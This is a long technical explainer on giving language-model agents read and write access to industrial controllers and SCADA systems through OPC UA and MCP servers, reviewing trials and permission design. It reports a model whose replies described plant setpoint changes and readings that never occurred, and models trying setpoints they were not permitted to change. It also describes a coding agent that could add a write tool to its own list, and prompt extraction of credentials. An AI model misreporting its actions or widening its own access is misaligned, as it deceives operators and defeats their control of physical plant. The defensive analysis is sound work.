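The models had three tools, written as Python functions. One read a node on an OPC UA server, one wrote a value to a node, and one adjusted a node's current value by an amount or a percentage. Hofmann and colleagues put a dictionary of the machine's parameters into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) so that a model could match a word such as "speed" to a node. They didn't train or fine-tune any model.

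The test rig was a Siemens S7-1500 PLC with four parameters. The researchers gave each of five models the same 50 synthetic commands and scored each command by the state of the parameters afterwards. GPT-5 mini got 49 right (98%), and GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano got 48 each (96%). Two open-weight models, which can be downloaded and run on site, got 45 each (90%).

Fifty commands are too few to rank the models. The 95% confidence interval for 45 correct answers runs from about 79% to 96%, which overlaps with the interval for 49, starting at about 90%. The models also had only four parameters to choose from, which made the task easier in that respect than at a real plant, where the OPC UA server may offer thousands. The five models tested are from 2025, and the trials below include newer ones.

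Scoring by state accepts any command that produces the right result. If the speed is 50 and the operator wants it 10 lower, writing 40 and adjusting by −10 are both correct. The thesis *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a stricter test of 100 cases, in which the model's command had to match a reference command. It also reports that 88% of model-generated sequences ran successfully and achieved their goal on a modular production system. These results are not comparable with the 90% to 98% on the Siemens rig because the tasks and scoring differ.

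### A missing minus sign

The five models made 15 errors in total. In the most instructive one, a model given the command "Reduce speed by 10" chose the right tool and parameter but passed 10 instead of −10. The tool adds its argument to the current value, so a machine running at 50 would go to 60 instead of 40.

Few of the checks described so far would stop this. The node is correct, the value is a number of the right type, and 60 is probably within the permitted range. The OPC UA server reports a successful write because the write did succeed. An approval prompt that shows "speed" and "10" looks much like what the operator just typed, so a busy operator would probably approve it.

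A wrapper's author can make it harder for a model to change a value in the wrong direction. The tool could take the direction as a separate argument, either "increase" or "decrease", and reject negative amounts. Better still, the wrapper could calculate the new value and show the person "speed: 50 → 60" before writing it. This preview would also reveal a change in the wrong unit or on the wrong scale.

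In another command scored as wrong, the model asked the user to confirm the change and left the parameter as it was. That scoring is fair if the model is meant to replace a touchscreen, where an operator expects a command to take effect. But a plant owner would much rather have a model that asks too often than one that speeds up a machine it should slow down, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. A trial meant to inform a decision about write access should report wrong changes separately from changes the model didn't make.

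### The login in the system prompt

Hofmann and colleagues also put the machine's credentials into the system prompt, which let the same three functions serve any machine whose details the prompt contained. This was convenient in a laboratory, but in a plant it would weaken the separation between reading and writing.

Anyone who gets the model to repeat its instructions has the login and can connect with an ordinary OPC UA client that has none of the tools' limits. With a cloud model such as GPT-5, the login also leaves the plant with every request and may end up in conversation logs. An MCP server can keep the login out of the conversation. For example, *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which only the MCP server has the OPC UA server's address, and the model receives just the tools' names, descriptions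 and arguments.

### A text variable that starts a machine

After testing their system on the rig, Hofmann and colleagues moved it to a spray-coating machine already in use. The operator could speak to the system. Qwen3, an open-weight model, wrote the replies, and a speech program read them aloud. One reply was "I increased the speed by 20% and started the process".

Setting the speed and starting the process are very different actions, but the model did both by writing to variables. The speed is a parameter, whereas the process starts when the model writes a text variable, which sets off a sequence that ends with a robot doing the coating. Control engineers often build machines with command variables like this, which do the same job as a start button. The PLC's program watches the variable and begins a sequence when a particular value appears in it.

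An OPC UA server treats a command variable like any other variable, so a client changes it through the Write service, just as it changes a setpoint. If the pumping station had a variable `Pump2.Command` next to `Pump2.SpeedSetpoint`, a general writing tool whose account had write permission for both could change either, and writing `START` to the first would pass a check of its data type. Blocking the Call service would prevent a model from starting the pump through a method, but the model could still start it by writing to `Pump2.Command`.

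A model can start a machine just by changing a setpoint. If the water in a pumping station's tower stands at 4 metres and the model raises the pump's starting level from 3 to 4.5 metres, the pump starts at once.

The OPC UA server's node descriptions are not enough to determine which variables are safe to change. The simulator by Xavier and colleagues marks its actuators as writable, but in a plant someone still has to find out what the PLC does when such a value changes. The control engineer can check this in the PLC's program, then give the wrapper a short list of nodes it may write. The server's roles can enforce the same list for any wrapper that connects.

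The person must also know whether a repeated write starts the sequence again. Some programs react only when the value changes, and others clear the variable after each start so that the next write counts as a new command. With the second kind, a retry may coat the same part twice.

### When the right answer depends on the machine

Taukoor and colleagues point out that the architecture on the spray-coating machine has no safety check between the model and the controller, although Hofmann and colleagues noted that someone could add one. Taukoor and colleagues then examined what information such a check would need. Their rules allow one of their test commands, "Open inlet valve for filling", when the tank is half full but forbid it when the tank is at 96%. A filter that reads only the text of the command cannot get both cases right, because the text is the same.

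They built 15 such pairs from three systems: a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. They took the filling station's rules from a real PLC program and wrote the others themselves. Four open-weight models had to answer "allow" or "deny", first from the command alone, then with the rules, then with the machine's current values as well. A model got credit for a pair only if both answers were right.

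| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and current values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The single successes in the first two columns were due to chance, since both halves of a pair gave the model identical input. Current values helped three of the models greatly, but Llama 3.1 8B still denied nearly everything. These are small models, well behind the best of 2026. A stronger one would probably score higher in the last column, but it could not reliably do better in the first two because the input lacks the necessary information.

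In a second test, Mistral 7B turned commands into proposed controller actions without seeing the machine's state. The hazardous commands asked for a value outside the permitted range, asked to bypass a protection, or claimed an approval that nothing supported. The model proposed an action for 123 of the 132 hazardous commands without a safety instruction, and for 83 with one. The instruction cut proposals for out-of-range values from 30 to 7, but the model still proposed an action for all ten commands that claimed an approval. A wrapper that requires a supervisor's approval therefore has to get it from the supervisor, because anyone can type that the supervisor has agreed.

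Filters designed to catch harmful text also did poorly. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock, a rule that blocks an action in certain machine states. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands.

Taukoor and colleagues recommend that the system translate the request into an action, read the current state from a trusted source, check the action against all the rules, and only then write. An ordinary program can do the checking. Theirs got all 15 pairs right, but only because it applied the same rules that defined the right answers. In a plant, the state could change between the check and the write, so the PLC should keep its own interlocks. With those in place, a bad command from the model does much less harm. Nobody executed any of these commands, even on a simulator.

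### Drilling a workpiece from Claude Desktop

A wrapper can also offer the model a machine's "skills", complete operations such as drilling a hole, instead of general write tools. Vieira da Silva and colleagues tried this in June 2025 on a laboratory production system, with Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Desktop. They gave the model three MCP tools. The first looked up a spindle speed for a given material and drill diameter, the second started the drilling through OPC UA, and the third sent a mobile robot to carry the workpiece between stations.

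Vieira da Silva and colleagues ran four scenarios, and the model completed all of them. In the simplest, it looked up the speed, drilled the part, and had the robot take it to assembly. When the part began at another station, the model added a transport step before drilling. When the user asked for a drill diameter that wasn't in the table, the model reported the problem and asked for another. When the user wrote "stainless steel" and the table had "stainless", the model retried with the shorter name without asking. The scenarios show that the arrangement can work, but the researchers didn't repeat them to obtain a success rate.

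Skills narrow what the model can do, because a drilling tool can't write to an arbitrary node. An assertion in the tool's code can enforce a limit on one operation, for example by rejecting any diameter above 50. A rule about order, such as using one tool only after another, goes into the tool's description and works only if the model follows it. In the drilling scenario, the model passes the spindle speed from the lookup tool to the drilling tool. If the drilling tool doesn't check the speed, the model could pass one that didn't come from the table. A wrapper's author could prevent this by having the drilling tool look up the speed itself.

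### Six modules and three ways to organise the agents

In October 2026, Köhle and colleagues from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich applied the idea to a simulation of a whole production line. Six modules around a hexagonal conveyor belt put wooden blocks on plates, inspect them, and deliver or recycle the result. Each module's OPC UA methods become MCP tools, so every tool call that moves a plate or inserts a block invokes an OPC UA method.

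The researchers compared three arrangements of agents (programs in which a model repeatedly chooses tools until the job is done). In the first, an orchestrator controlled the belt and delegated work to one agent per module. In the second, the module agents negotiated directly with their neighbours. In the third, a single agent had all the tools. All used Gemma4:31B, an open-weight model that ran on one workstation. Each arrangement attempted each of nine production tasks ten times.

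| Task | Orchestrator | Peer agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary orders, including a refill and a recycled plate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| One assembly module holds only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| One assembly module reports success but places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| One belt segment reports success but doesn't move the plate | 100% | 50% | 40% |
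| Mean over the nine tasks | 87% | 93% | 93% |

The last two faults are good tests of whether a model checks a misleading success message against the plate's position or the inspection result. The single agent did this well for the assembly module but badly for the belt, where it often repeated the same move until it ran out of time.

The percentages understate how much retries matter on real equipment. With defective blocks, the orchestrator kept sending plates back and forth between assembly and inspection. Even its two successful runs took 258 and 292 tool calls, when someone who knew about the fault would have needed only 18. In a factory, most of those calls would move something. A limit on calls per order would stop such a loop early, and the wrapper can enforce it without any information about the fault.

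The main safeguard is a filter that runs before each call to the model and removes tools that make no physical sense in the line's current state, such as inspecting a plate that nobody has loaded. This prevents calls that the controllers would have rejected. The filter doesn't check permission, so a physically possible tool stays on the list whether or not a person wants the model to use it. Only the refill requires an operator's confirmation.

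The filter also relies on accurate information about the line. Here the simulator publishes an event after every change, and the software uses these events to describe the factory's current state in the model's prompt. Without that description, the single agent's mean fell from 93% to 88%. On a real line, the software would have to work out the state from noisy, delayed sensor readings.

Because the prompt in this design gives the model the state of the line, an owner could also use the model only as an adviser. With all the method tools removed, it would still have the position of each plate and could suggest the next step. Köhle and colleagues propose a middle course, in which the agents work out a sequence of calls in simulation and an engineer reviews it before it runs on hardware.

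### Putting a check in front of the plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several kinds of check on models responding to 20 fault scenarios, such as failed pumps and lost cooling, in a simulated chemical plant. The models sent their commands to the simulator, not to an OPC UA server. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With an agent using GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B and a check on each action, it stopped in 5 to 8. This difference combines the effects of the agent and the check.

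The comparison is cleaner for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. The plant stopped in 13 scenarios without a check, in 7 with fixed rules about evidence, authority and operating limits, and in 15 with a second language model acting as judge. Rules in ordinary code are therefore the better starting point for an owner who wants a check between a weak model and a controller. In four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, none of the single actions evaluated could have kept the plant running, so no check could have helped by choosing a better one.

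Another way is to have a person trigger the consequential step. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant that writes programs for a Mitsubishi PLC on a small sorting machine. Its four levels are advice, code, compilation and deployment, and the engineer triggers the last two. The paper demonstrates the assistant but reports no success rates. The list of signals wasn't enough for the model, so the researchers also had to explain where the magazines stood and which way the belt ran.

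The most realistic trial ran on equipment that people use every day. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let models change setpoints on a PLC-run air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, which supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The models were GLM-5.2, one of the largest open-weight models, and gpt-5.6-sol, a later OpenAI model than those on the Siemens rig. They had to raise either the chamber's dew point or its temperature into a target band.

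Every command went through one piece of code. It checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value lay in the permitted range and whether a person had recently written to the plant. It then applied limits on the size of each step, the change per hour, the total change and the time between changes. It wrote the value only after that, then read it back and logged the result.

The controlled value reached its band in 12 of 14 runs. In the two failed runs, other users' experiments had warmed the chamber beforehand, and neither run fairly tested whether the target was reachable. The code refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not permit, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one exceeded the limit on a single step.

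The fifteen refused attempts are less serious than they look, because the researchers deliberately didn't tell the models which setpoint they could change. Eleven were attempts to change the chilled-water setpoint, which should be adjusted along with the supply air according to the plant's operating knowledge. A competent model will try any setpoint it can connect to its goal. An owner who wants to confine it to one setpoint has to enforce that limit in code, and should expect refusals even when the model is working sensibly.

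The models' accounts of their own actions were less reliable than their control of the plant. In at least four runs, the replies described setpoint changes that hadn't taken place. In one temperature run, GLM-5.2 sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its replies described five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. It twice found the setpoint unchanged and attributed this to the plant. gpt-5.6-sol took readings in every turn, and 4% to 19% of its factual claims in a run lacked support, compared with 24% to 68% for GLM-5.2.

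The same thing can happen in an advisory deployment with no write tools, and an operator who believes such a report might not make the change themselves. The log of the code that sends the commands, or the setpoint on the SCADA screen, would show that nothing had changed.

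## The WinCC OA server: write access set by a list of tool names

Most of these trials gave a model access to a few settings on one machine. A SCADA system holds the tags of a whole plant, along with its alarm limits, archives and operator screens, so an MCP server attached to one can change far more. WinCC OA (WinCC Open Architecture) is a Siemens SCADA product used in waterworks and other plants. Its developers publish an MCP server for it, and one line in a text file determines whether a model has write access.

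### Who publishes it

ETM professional control, the Siemens subsidiary that makes WinCC OA, has its name on the package page for version 1.3.1 of its *WinCC OA MCP Server*. The source code is in WinCC OA's public collection on GitHub, which Siemens's WinCC OA team maintains. The team lists the server as one of its own examples rather than a partner's, and offers everything in the collection "as-is", without warranties. It promises a Siemens support article for each official example, but the entry for this one reads "Coming soon".

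The "ae" in the repository's name probably stands for "application example". Siemens' *WinCC OA Blueprint for a Waste Water Treatment / Water Treatment Plant* (2025) includes the company's general terms for such examples. Under these terms, the examples need not pass the tests and quality inspections of a paid product, and users are responsible for checking that they work. The blueprint doesn't mention the MCP server, but the terms fit how the team presents it. An owner gets code from people who know WinCC OA well but has to test it.

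The repository has 21 stars on GitHub, and AgentIndex's *WinCC OA MCP Server* lists its last update as 27 May 2026.

### Inside the SCADA project

A WinCC OA project runs as a set of separate processes called managers. Some are drivers that exchange values with PLCs, and others run the operators' screens or scripts. WinCC OA keeps the values in datapoints, its equivalent of tags.

The MCP server runs in a JavaScript Manager, a process that gives JavaScript programs full access to WinCC OA's programming interface. To install it, an engineer creates a folder in the project's `javascript` directory, installs the package there, and adds a JavaScript Manager with the path `mcpServer/index_http.js`. At start-up the manager connects to the project's Event and Data managers, as every manager does, and then loads the MCP server's code. The MCP server is part of the SCADA system, unlike the OPC UA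 wrappers described earlier, which log in to a server from outside.

The WinCC OA server sits above the control equipment, which limits what that equipment can do to stop a write. Suppose the pumping station uses WinCC OA, and the pumps' stop level is a datapoint that a driver copies to the PLC. If a model changes the datapoint, the driver sends the new level over the same connection it uses for operators' changes, so an OPC UA server on the PLC can't distinguish the model's change from an operator's. The owner could make the node read-only there, but then operators couldn't change the stop level from their screens either.

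### One token for every caller

MCP clients connect to the server over HTTP, by default on port 3000 of the same computer, and must send a token that matches `MCP_API_TOKEN` in the `.env` settings file. ETM allows any string as the token but recommends a random one and gives commands for generating it.

The documented set-up uses a single token for all callers, so the server does not identify the person or role behind a call. To let engineers write but limit operators to reading, an owner would need a second copy of the server with its own token and tool list. Each Claude Desktop user also has the token in plain text in a configuration file. For a client on another machine, WinCC OA's current README adds the option `--allow-http`, which permits an unencrypted connection and so exposes the token.

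### The TOOLS line

The `.env` file also holds a comma-separated list called `TOOLS`, and the server loads only what is on it. The default is a read-only list of six entries, which ETM calls a "safe starting point". They let a model read datapoints (`datapoints/dp_basic`) and their types (`datapoints/dp_types`), query the archive (`archive/archive_query`), look up descriptions (`common/common_query`) and value ranges (`pv_range/pv_range_query`), and list the project's managers (`manager/manager_list`). ETM's documentation gives each entry in full, while Ignition, the SCADA product covered in the next section, uses a wildcard list. A new release can't add an entry to an existing list, which avoids the problem kukapay's users had when two tools became five. However, an entry may cover several functions, so a release could still change what `dp_basic` includes.

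The sample file in the current README has two active `TOOLS` lines. The first, under the comment "Full feature set", includes `datapoints/dp_set`, the tool that writes values. The second is a read-only list. Node.js programs commonly read such files with the dotenv library, which keeps the last value when a name appears twice. If the MCP server also keeps the last value, the sample gives read-only access only because of the order of the lines. Someone who deletes or comments out the second line would then give the model write access without typing the name of a write tool. An owner should keep a single `TOOLS` line in the file.

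Earlier samples enabled the write tool, `dp_set`. It is in the only `TOOLS` line in version 1.2.0 of ETM professional control's *WinCC OA MCP Server*, and in the active line in version 1.3.1, where the read-only list is commented out. Anyone who copied either sample has a server that can write, and updating the package wouldn't normally change their `.env` file.

Glama's *WinCC OA MCP Server* describes an experimental VS Code extension, written by Richard Janisch, that automates the installation of ETM's server. The extension's sample settings include `dp_set` and `dp_create`, and they make the server listen on all of the computer's network interfaces, so other machines can reach it unless a firewall blocks them. The extension keeps the `.env` file in a different folder from the one in ETM's instructions, so an auditor has to find the copy that the running server reads.

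### Twenty tools to leave out

In the README for version 1.2.0, ETM warns about changes to datapoint values and names two tools to exclude, `dp_set` and `dp_create`. The current warning covers changes to "system configuration and runtime data" and lists 20 tools to exclude.

| Category | Tools to exclude | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Datapoints | `dp_set`, `dp_create`, `dp_type_create` | Values, new datapoints and new types |
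| Alarms | `alarm_set`, `alarm_delete` | Alarm thresholds and notifications |
| Archives | `archive_set`, `archive_delete` | How the system stores historical data |
| Common settings | `common_set`, `common_delete` | Descriptions, aliases, formats and units |
| Value ranges | `pv_range_set`, `pv_range_delete` | Minimum and maximum values |
| Managers | `manager_control`, `manager_add`, `manager_remove`, `manager_properties` | Starting, stopping and managing WinCC OA's processes |
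| Dashboards | `dashboard`, `widget` | Visualisation dashboards |
| OPC UA | `opcua_connection`, `opcua_address` | Connections to OPC UA servers |
| MQTT | `mqtt_connection` | Connections to brokers, and links from topics to datapoints |

The two warnings don't show whether ETM added the other tools after version 1.2.0 or left them out of the earlier warning. Either way, an owner who still relies on the earlier README would look for only two tool names and could miss the rest.

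Several of these tools could cause trouble at the pumping station without changing a setpoint. A model could use `common_set` to change the unit of the tower level from metres to centimetres, and operators would see "4 cm" for a nearly full tower. It could use `alarm_set` to raise the temperature at which motor 2 triggers an alarm, or `manager_control` to stop the driver that communicates with the PLC. The PLC would keep running the pumps, but operators could no longer see live readings or send commands.

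ETM doesn't ask owners to exclude the icon tool, which creates and deletes image files, because it leaves SCADA data alone.

### opcua_connection on both lists

The current README lists `opcua/opcua_connection` among the tools to exclude, but its "Example read-only configuration" a few lines later includes it. Version 1.3.1 has the same contradiction. The default list in the sample file omits the tool, so the README contains two different read-only lists.

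ETM describes the OPC UA tools as a way to connect to OPC UA servers and browse their address spaces. Browsing changes nothing, but a connection in WinCC OA is a lasting part of the project. According to WinCC OA's *OPC UA*, each connection requires an internal datapoint of the type `_OPCUAServer` and an entry in the project's configuration file. A tool that sets up a new connection therefore has to write to the project's configuration, so the exclusion list is the one to follow in treating it as a write tool.

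The tool probably can't operate a pump by itself. A model would also need to link a datapoint to a node on the new connection, apparently with `opcua_address`, and then change the value with `dp_set`. But a SCADA server is usually on the control network, where it can reach equipment that an office computer can't. An owner who copies the example configuration may let a model connect the SCADA system to other OPC UA servers on that network and browse their contents. `opcua_connect` in mwieczorkiewicz's program raises a similar concern, except that a connection in WinCC OA remains in the project after the conversation ends.

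### The manager runs as root

Even if `dp_set` is on the list, WinCC OA could still block a write through its own permissions. Groups have numbered permission levels called bits, and WinCC OA combines the bits of all the groups a user belongs to. An engineer can use the `_auth` setting to require a particular bit for changing a particular datapoint.

None of this restricts the MCP server in its usual set-up. All managers start as the user `root` unless someone specifies another, according to *General options* in the WinCC OA 3.18 manual. The `root` user has every permission bit, and WinCC OA's *_auth (Authorization)* states that the `_auth` setting does not affect it. WinCC OA's *Global settings valid for all managers* describes `root` as "allowing everything and controlling nothing", which it calls desirable for drivers but not for a user interface. An MCP server is much closer to a user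 interface, since it passes on requests that someone typed.

ETM's start instructions give only the manager type and the script path, so an engineer who follows them gets a manager that runs as `root`. The few remaining limits lie outside the ordinary permissions. For example, WinCC OA's *Command Channel* specifies that the normal write function cannot change the datapoints that hold user accounts. The PLC's program may also reject a value. For an ordinary setpoint, though, only the tool list separates reading from writing within the SCADA system.

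An owner can change this with the manager option `-user`. The current manual for WinCC OA's own OPC UA server, which also runs as `root` by default, recommends a dedicated user as one way to improve security, and the same measure suits the MCP server. The details matter:

- The option has to come before the script's path. WinCC OA's *Basic Configuration of the Node.js® Interface* specifies that anything after the path goes to the script, so a misplaced `-user` would most likely leave the manager running as `root`.
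- The user needs permission to read, or the manager can't start, but must lack the bits that allow writing. The predefined user `para` is unsuitable because it has bits 1 to 5.
- A datapoint whose write level is 0 accepts changes from any user. WinCC OA also combines user and manager permissions with "or", so a write permission for the manager is enough even if its user has none.
- WinCC OA checks permission to acknowledge an alarm against the alarm's class, not against `_auth`, so the owner has to withhold that separately.
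- `root` needs a password. Predefined users start with an empty one, according to WinCC OA's *Users*, and a script can switch to another user if it supplies the right password. A script that starts as `root` can switch without one.

The last point concerns changes to the program, since a model can't switch users unless a tool lets it. But ETM invites its users to add custom tools, and these can use the whole programming interface.

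These permissions are a weaker way to limit what a model can read. WinCC OA doesn't apply `_auth` to historical queries, so a model that can't read a datapoint's current value may still get its past values through `archive_query`.

The owner should test the restricted account by trying a write and then checking the datapoint. WinCC OA's *Class WinccoaManager* documents two basic functions for setting a value. `dpSet` returns before the system has made the change, and the change can still fail. `dpSetWait` waits and reports errors such as missing write access. If the MCP tool relies on `dpSet`, a model could tell an operator that the stop level is now 4.5 metres even though WinCC OA has refused the change.

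### Adding datapoints/dp_set

Suppose the pumping station has the default list, and an engineer wants to try one setpoint change from Claude Desktop. The engineer opens `.env`, adds a comma and `datapoints/dp_set` to the end of the `TOOLS` line, and saves the file.

Anyone who can edit files in the project's folder on the SCADA server can do this, and they don't need a WinCC OA password. An operator who runs Claude Desktop on another computer normally can't edit those files. But in ETM's basic set-up, the client and the server run on the same computer, so the person who chats with the model may also be able to edit the list.

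The model itself may be able to edit the list too. ETM also gives instructions for Claude Code, a coding agent that can change files and run commands. If the agent runs on the SCADA server under an account with access to the project folder, it could add `dp_set` to the list. The agent's own approval settings would be the only barrier, and a person reviewing a long series of file edits could easily approve this one.

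Programs of this kind normally read `.env` only when they start, so the engineer has to restart the JavaScript Manager from the WinCC OA console. The rest of the project can keep running. Installing the server is more disruptive because, as Janisch notes, the user has to restart the whole project after adding the manager. Once the client has reconnected and fetched the tool list again, everyone who has the token can use `dp_set`, not just the engineer.

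The edit leaves little trace. The file's modification time changes, and the manager's restart may appear in the system's logs, but ETM's README doesn't describe any record of changes to the list. WinCC OA has a function for reporting security events, but a script has to call it. Developers tend to keep `.env` files out of version control because they contain secrets, so the project's change history probably won't show the edit. If the engineer removes `dp_set` after an hour and restarts the manager, nothing in the file's contents would show that the server had ever allowed writes. An owner can address this by restricting who may edit the file and having the operating system log every change to it.

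Writes through the tool are also hard to trace to a person. All callers share a token and the manager runs as `root`, so any record WinCC OA keeps of who made a change would show `root`. If the manager ran under a dedicated account without write permission, the same edit would still add `dp_set` to the model's tools, but WinCC OA would refuse the new stop level and put an error in its log viewer.

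## Ignition: tools written as scripts, and read-only switches over read-write keys

ETM supplies the tools for WinCC OA, and an owner chooses among them. Inductive Automation, the US company that makes the SCADA product Ignition, ships its official MCP module without any tools, and users write each one as a script. An owner therefore has to read the scripts to know what a model can change.

Ignition's central program, the gateway, exchanges tag values with PLCs and serves the operators' screens. Engineers build screens and scripts in a separate program, the Designer, and save them in projects on the gateway.

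### The official module

Inductive Automation (2025) announced the module as a proof of concept on 17 September 2025 and planned to release it in 2026. Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access* offers a build from February 2026, free but without support, to people who want to experiment. The module has not reached version 1.0, and Inductive Automation now plans to release it with Ignition 2027 in February 2027, adding a web page for configuration and some ready-made tools. The early-access build will keep working with Ignition 8.3 but won't get new features.

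In the forum thread *Ignition MCP Server*, an employee compares writing these tools to using WebDev, an older Ignition module. Engineers write scripts for both, but a WebDev script runs on the gateway when a web request arrives, while an MCP module script runs when a model calls the tool.

### What a tool's script may do

At the pumping station, a tool that reports the temperature of motor 2 needs little more than this line:

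```python
system.tag.readBlocking(["[default]Station/Motor2Temp"])
```

A tool that lowers the pumps' stop level needs a very similar one:

```python
system.tag.writeBlocking(["[default]Station/StopLevel"], [4.5])
```

The module treats both scripts as tools, and one script can contain both lines. Other Ignition functions let a script change databases or acknowledge alarms.

According to Inductive Automation's *system.tag.writeBlocking*, Ignition blocks the function for client users who lack permission to edit tags but doesn't restrict scripts in the gateway's scope. MCP tools almost certainly run in that scope, as WebDev scripts do. A tag write from a gateway script normally carries no user, role or security zone, and Ignition treats it as coming from the system. The caller's key therefore determines who may use the MCP server but doesn't limit what a tool's script can do, so everyone who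 calls the same tool writes with the same rights. WinCC OA has a similar problem when its MCP server runs as `root`.

Ignition can also restrict writes to individual tags. Inductive Automation's *Tag Security Properties* describes a list of security levels that may write to a tag, and a separate Read Only property. The list probably won't stop a gateway script, because there is no user to check. The Read Only property may stop one, since a user in the forum thread *User role confusion* found that it blocked a script as well as client users. It suits a motor temperature but not the stop level, which operators need to change. Ignition's OPC UA server has defaults for anonymous users, but they don't apply to a script that writes tags inside the gateway.

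### One permission rule and an asterisk

In the early-access version, an administrator sets up each MCP server with a text file called `config.json`. For a pumping station adviser, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "title": "Pump adviser",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "permissions": {
    "type": "AllOf",
    "securityLevels": [{"name": "Advisers", "children": []}]
  },
  "tools": {"project/PumpStation": "*"},
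  "resources": {},
  "prompts": {}
}
```

The `permissions` block applies to the whole MCP server, so a caller whose key has the `Advisers` level can use every tool on it. The file cannot set a stricter rule for a single tool. But one gateway can host several MCP servers at different addresses, so an owner can put reading tools on one server and writing tools on another, each with its own security level and key.

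The asterisk exposes every tool in the `PumpStation` project. Suppose the adviser starts with two tools that read the tower level and the motor temperatures. A colleague working on a different assistant then adds `set_stop_level` to the same project and saves it. The adviser now offers that tool too, even though nobody has changed `config.json`, the key or the client's settings. By default, Ignition ends a session after 30 idle minutes or two hours in total, and a client normally fetches the tool list again when it reconnects. The adviser's users could have a write tool the same afternoon. If their client asks for approval of new tools, they may first learn of the change from that prompt.

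An administrator can replace the asterisk, which is reasonable on a test system but not in a plant, with an array that lists particular tools. A new script then stays hidden until someone adds it to the file. Inductive Automation mentions this option but warns only that the asterisk may cause "context pollution", or unneeded tool descriptions in the model's input. The company's examples all use the asterisk for a project's tools, as do the configurations that at least six users posted in the same thread.

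The array fixes the names of the tools but not their code. The same colleague could add a `writeBlocking` line to the script behind `read_tower_level` without changing the array. The tool may also call a function in the project's shared script library, which other people edit for other purposes. A separate project for the adviser's tools would keep unrelated work out and leave the owner fewer scripts to check after each change.

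The ready-made tools planned for version 1.0 may not appear automatically. In the design the employee described, an administrator maps tools from a project or an Ignition module into each MCP server. If version 1.0 keeps this design, an asterisk after `project/PumpStation` won't cover tools that come with another module.

### What else the key can open

MCP clients connect to the official module with an Ignition API key. The same kind of key works with the gateway's web API, which programs use to manage configuration and projects. Inductive Automation's *API Keys* warns that keys can modify configuration, tags and projects, and recommends giving each key appropriate security levels.

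The web API can also create MCP servers. The quick set-up in the early-access announcement is a single command that sends a complete configuration, including the asterisk, to the gateway with an API key. If the owner later puts that key in the MCP client's settings, any person or coding agent (such as Claude Code) that can read the settings file could set up another MCP server with more tools.

A key for an adviser doesn't need write permission. Inductive Automation's *Gateway General Security Settings* describes separate permissions for reading and writing the gateway's settings. Write permission includes read permission, but not the reverse.

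Some users have granted more permissions than they need while trying to fix connection problems. Many people trying the early-access module got "403 Forbidden" errors and received differing advice. One user in Inductive Automation's thread added the key's security level to the gateway's write permissions and still got the error. That key could presumably change the gateway's configuration but not open the MCP server. Another user gave a key only access and read permissions. It could fetch general information from the web API, but the MCP server still refused it.

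If the owner enables auditing, Ignition records changes made through the web API, with the user, network address and key. It doesn't record read-only requests.

### Why engineers want write access

Inductive Automation asked people to complete a survey before downloading the module. About 75% of respondents were controls or automation engineers, and over 70% rated themselves intermediate to advanced with AI tools. About 80% chose project development as a use, such as writing scripts and building screens in Perspective, Ignition's module for browser-based displays. Data analysis and real-time troubleshooting were chosen nearly as often. About 75% used Claude Desktop.

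The company didn't report how many people answered. They answered to get the download, so the results describe what they hoped to do more than what they did. Those hopes are plausible, and they involve changing projects. People also mentioned advisory uses. One integrator passed on a request from a factory whose engineers couldn't find the right screen for their data and didn't know how to query the database. They wanted to type a question and get the result, which requires only read access.

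The official module had no tools for either use, and an employee wrote that there were no plans to add tools that create project resources. Developers outside the company had already published some. jsgorana's *ignition-mcp* offers 43 tools, and Nodeblue's *ignition-mcp-server* offers 17. WhiskeyHouse has published three quite different versions of its server.

| MCP server | Tools | Write switch and default | What the switch covers |
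|---|---|---|---|
| jsgorana's | 43 | `IGNITION_ALLOW_WRITES`, off | All tools that the developer classes as mutating |
| Nodeblue's | 17 | `--enable-writes`, off | Tag writes and script execution |
| WhiskeyHouse's first version | About 45 | None documented | Nothing |
| WhiskeyHouse's second version | 37 | `IGNITION_MCP_ENABLE_SCRIPT_EXECUTION`, off | Script execution only |
| WhiskeyHouse's current version | 92, plus six that combine them | None documented | Nothing |

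### jsgorana's server and the switch left on

Ignition's web API covers projects and configuration, but not live tag values, tag history or alarms. jsgorana's server therefore calls the gateway's web API with an API key and uses a small WebDev project, called the bridge, for everything else. It signs its requests to the bridge with a shared secret.

By default, `IGNITION_ALLOW_WRITES` is `false` and the wrapper refuses all calls to mutating tools. When it is `true`, each of these calls must also include `confirm=true`. jsgorana says the assistant adds this after the user approves the action, but the wrapper can't check whether the model asked. Deleting a project or screen also requires its exact name, which helps prevent deleting the wrong one.

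A third setting, `IGNITION_TAG_WRITE_ALLOWLIST`, limits tag writes to paths that match a list of patterns. An owner could use it to let a model change `Station/StopLevel` and no other tag. The list is empty by default, so if someone turns writes on and sets nothing else, the wrapper allows writes to every tag.

The installation instructions weaken the read-only default. They tell the user to give the API key's security level both read and write access to the gateway, because calls otherwise fail with a 403 error. The wrapper still blocks changes to projects and configuration by default, but anyone who copies the key from the client's settings can make those changes without the wrapper. For an advisory deployment, the owner could try granting read permission alone.

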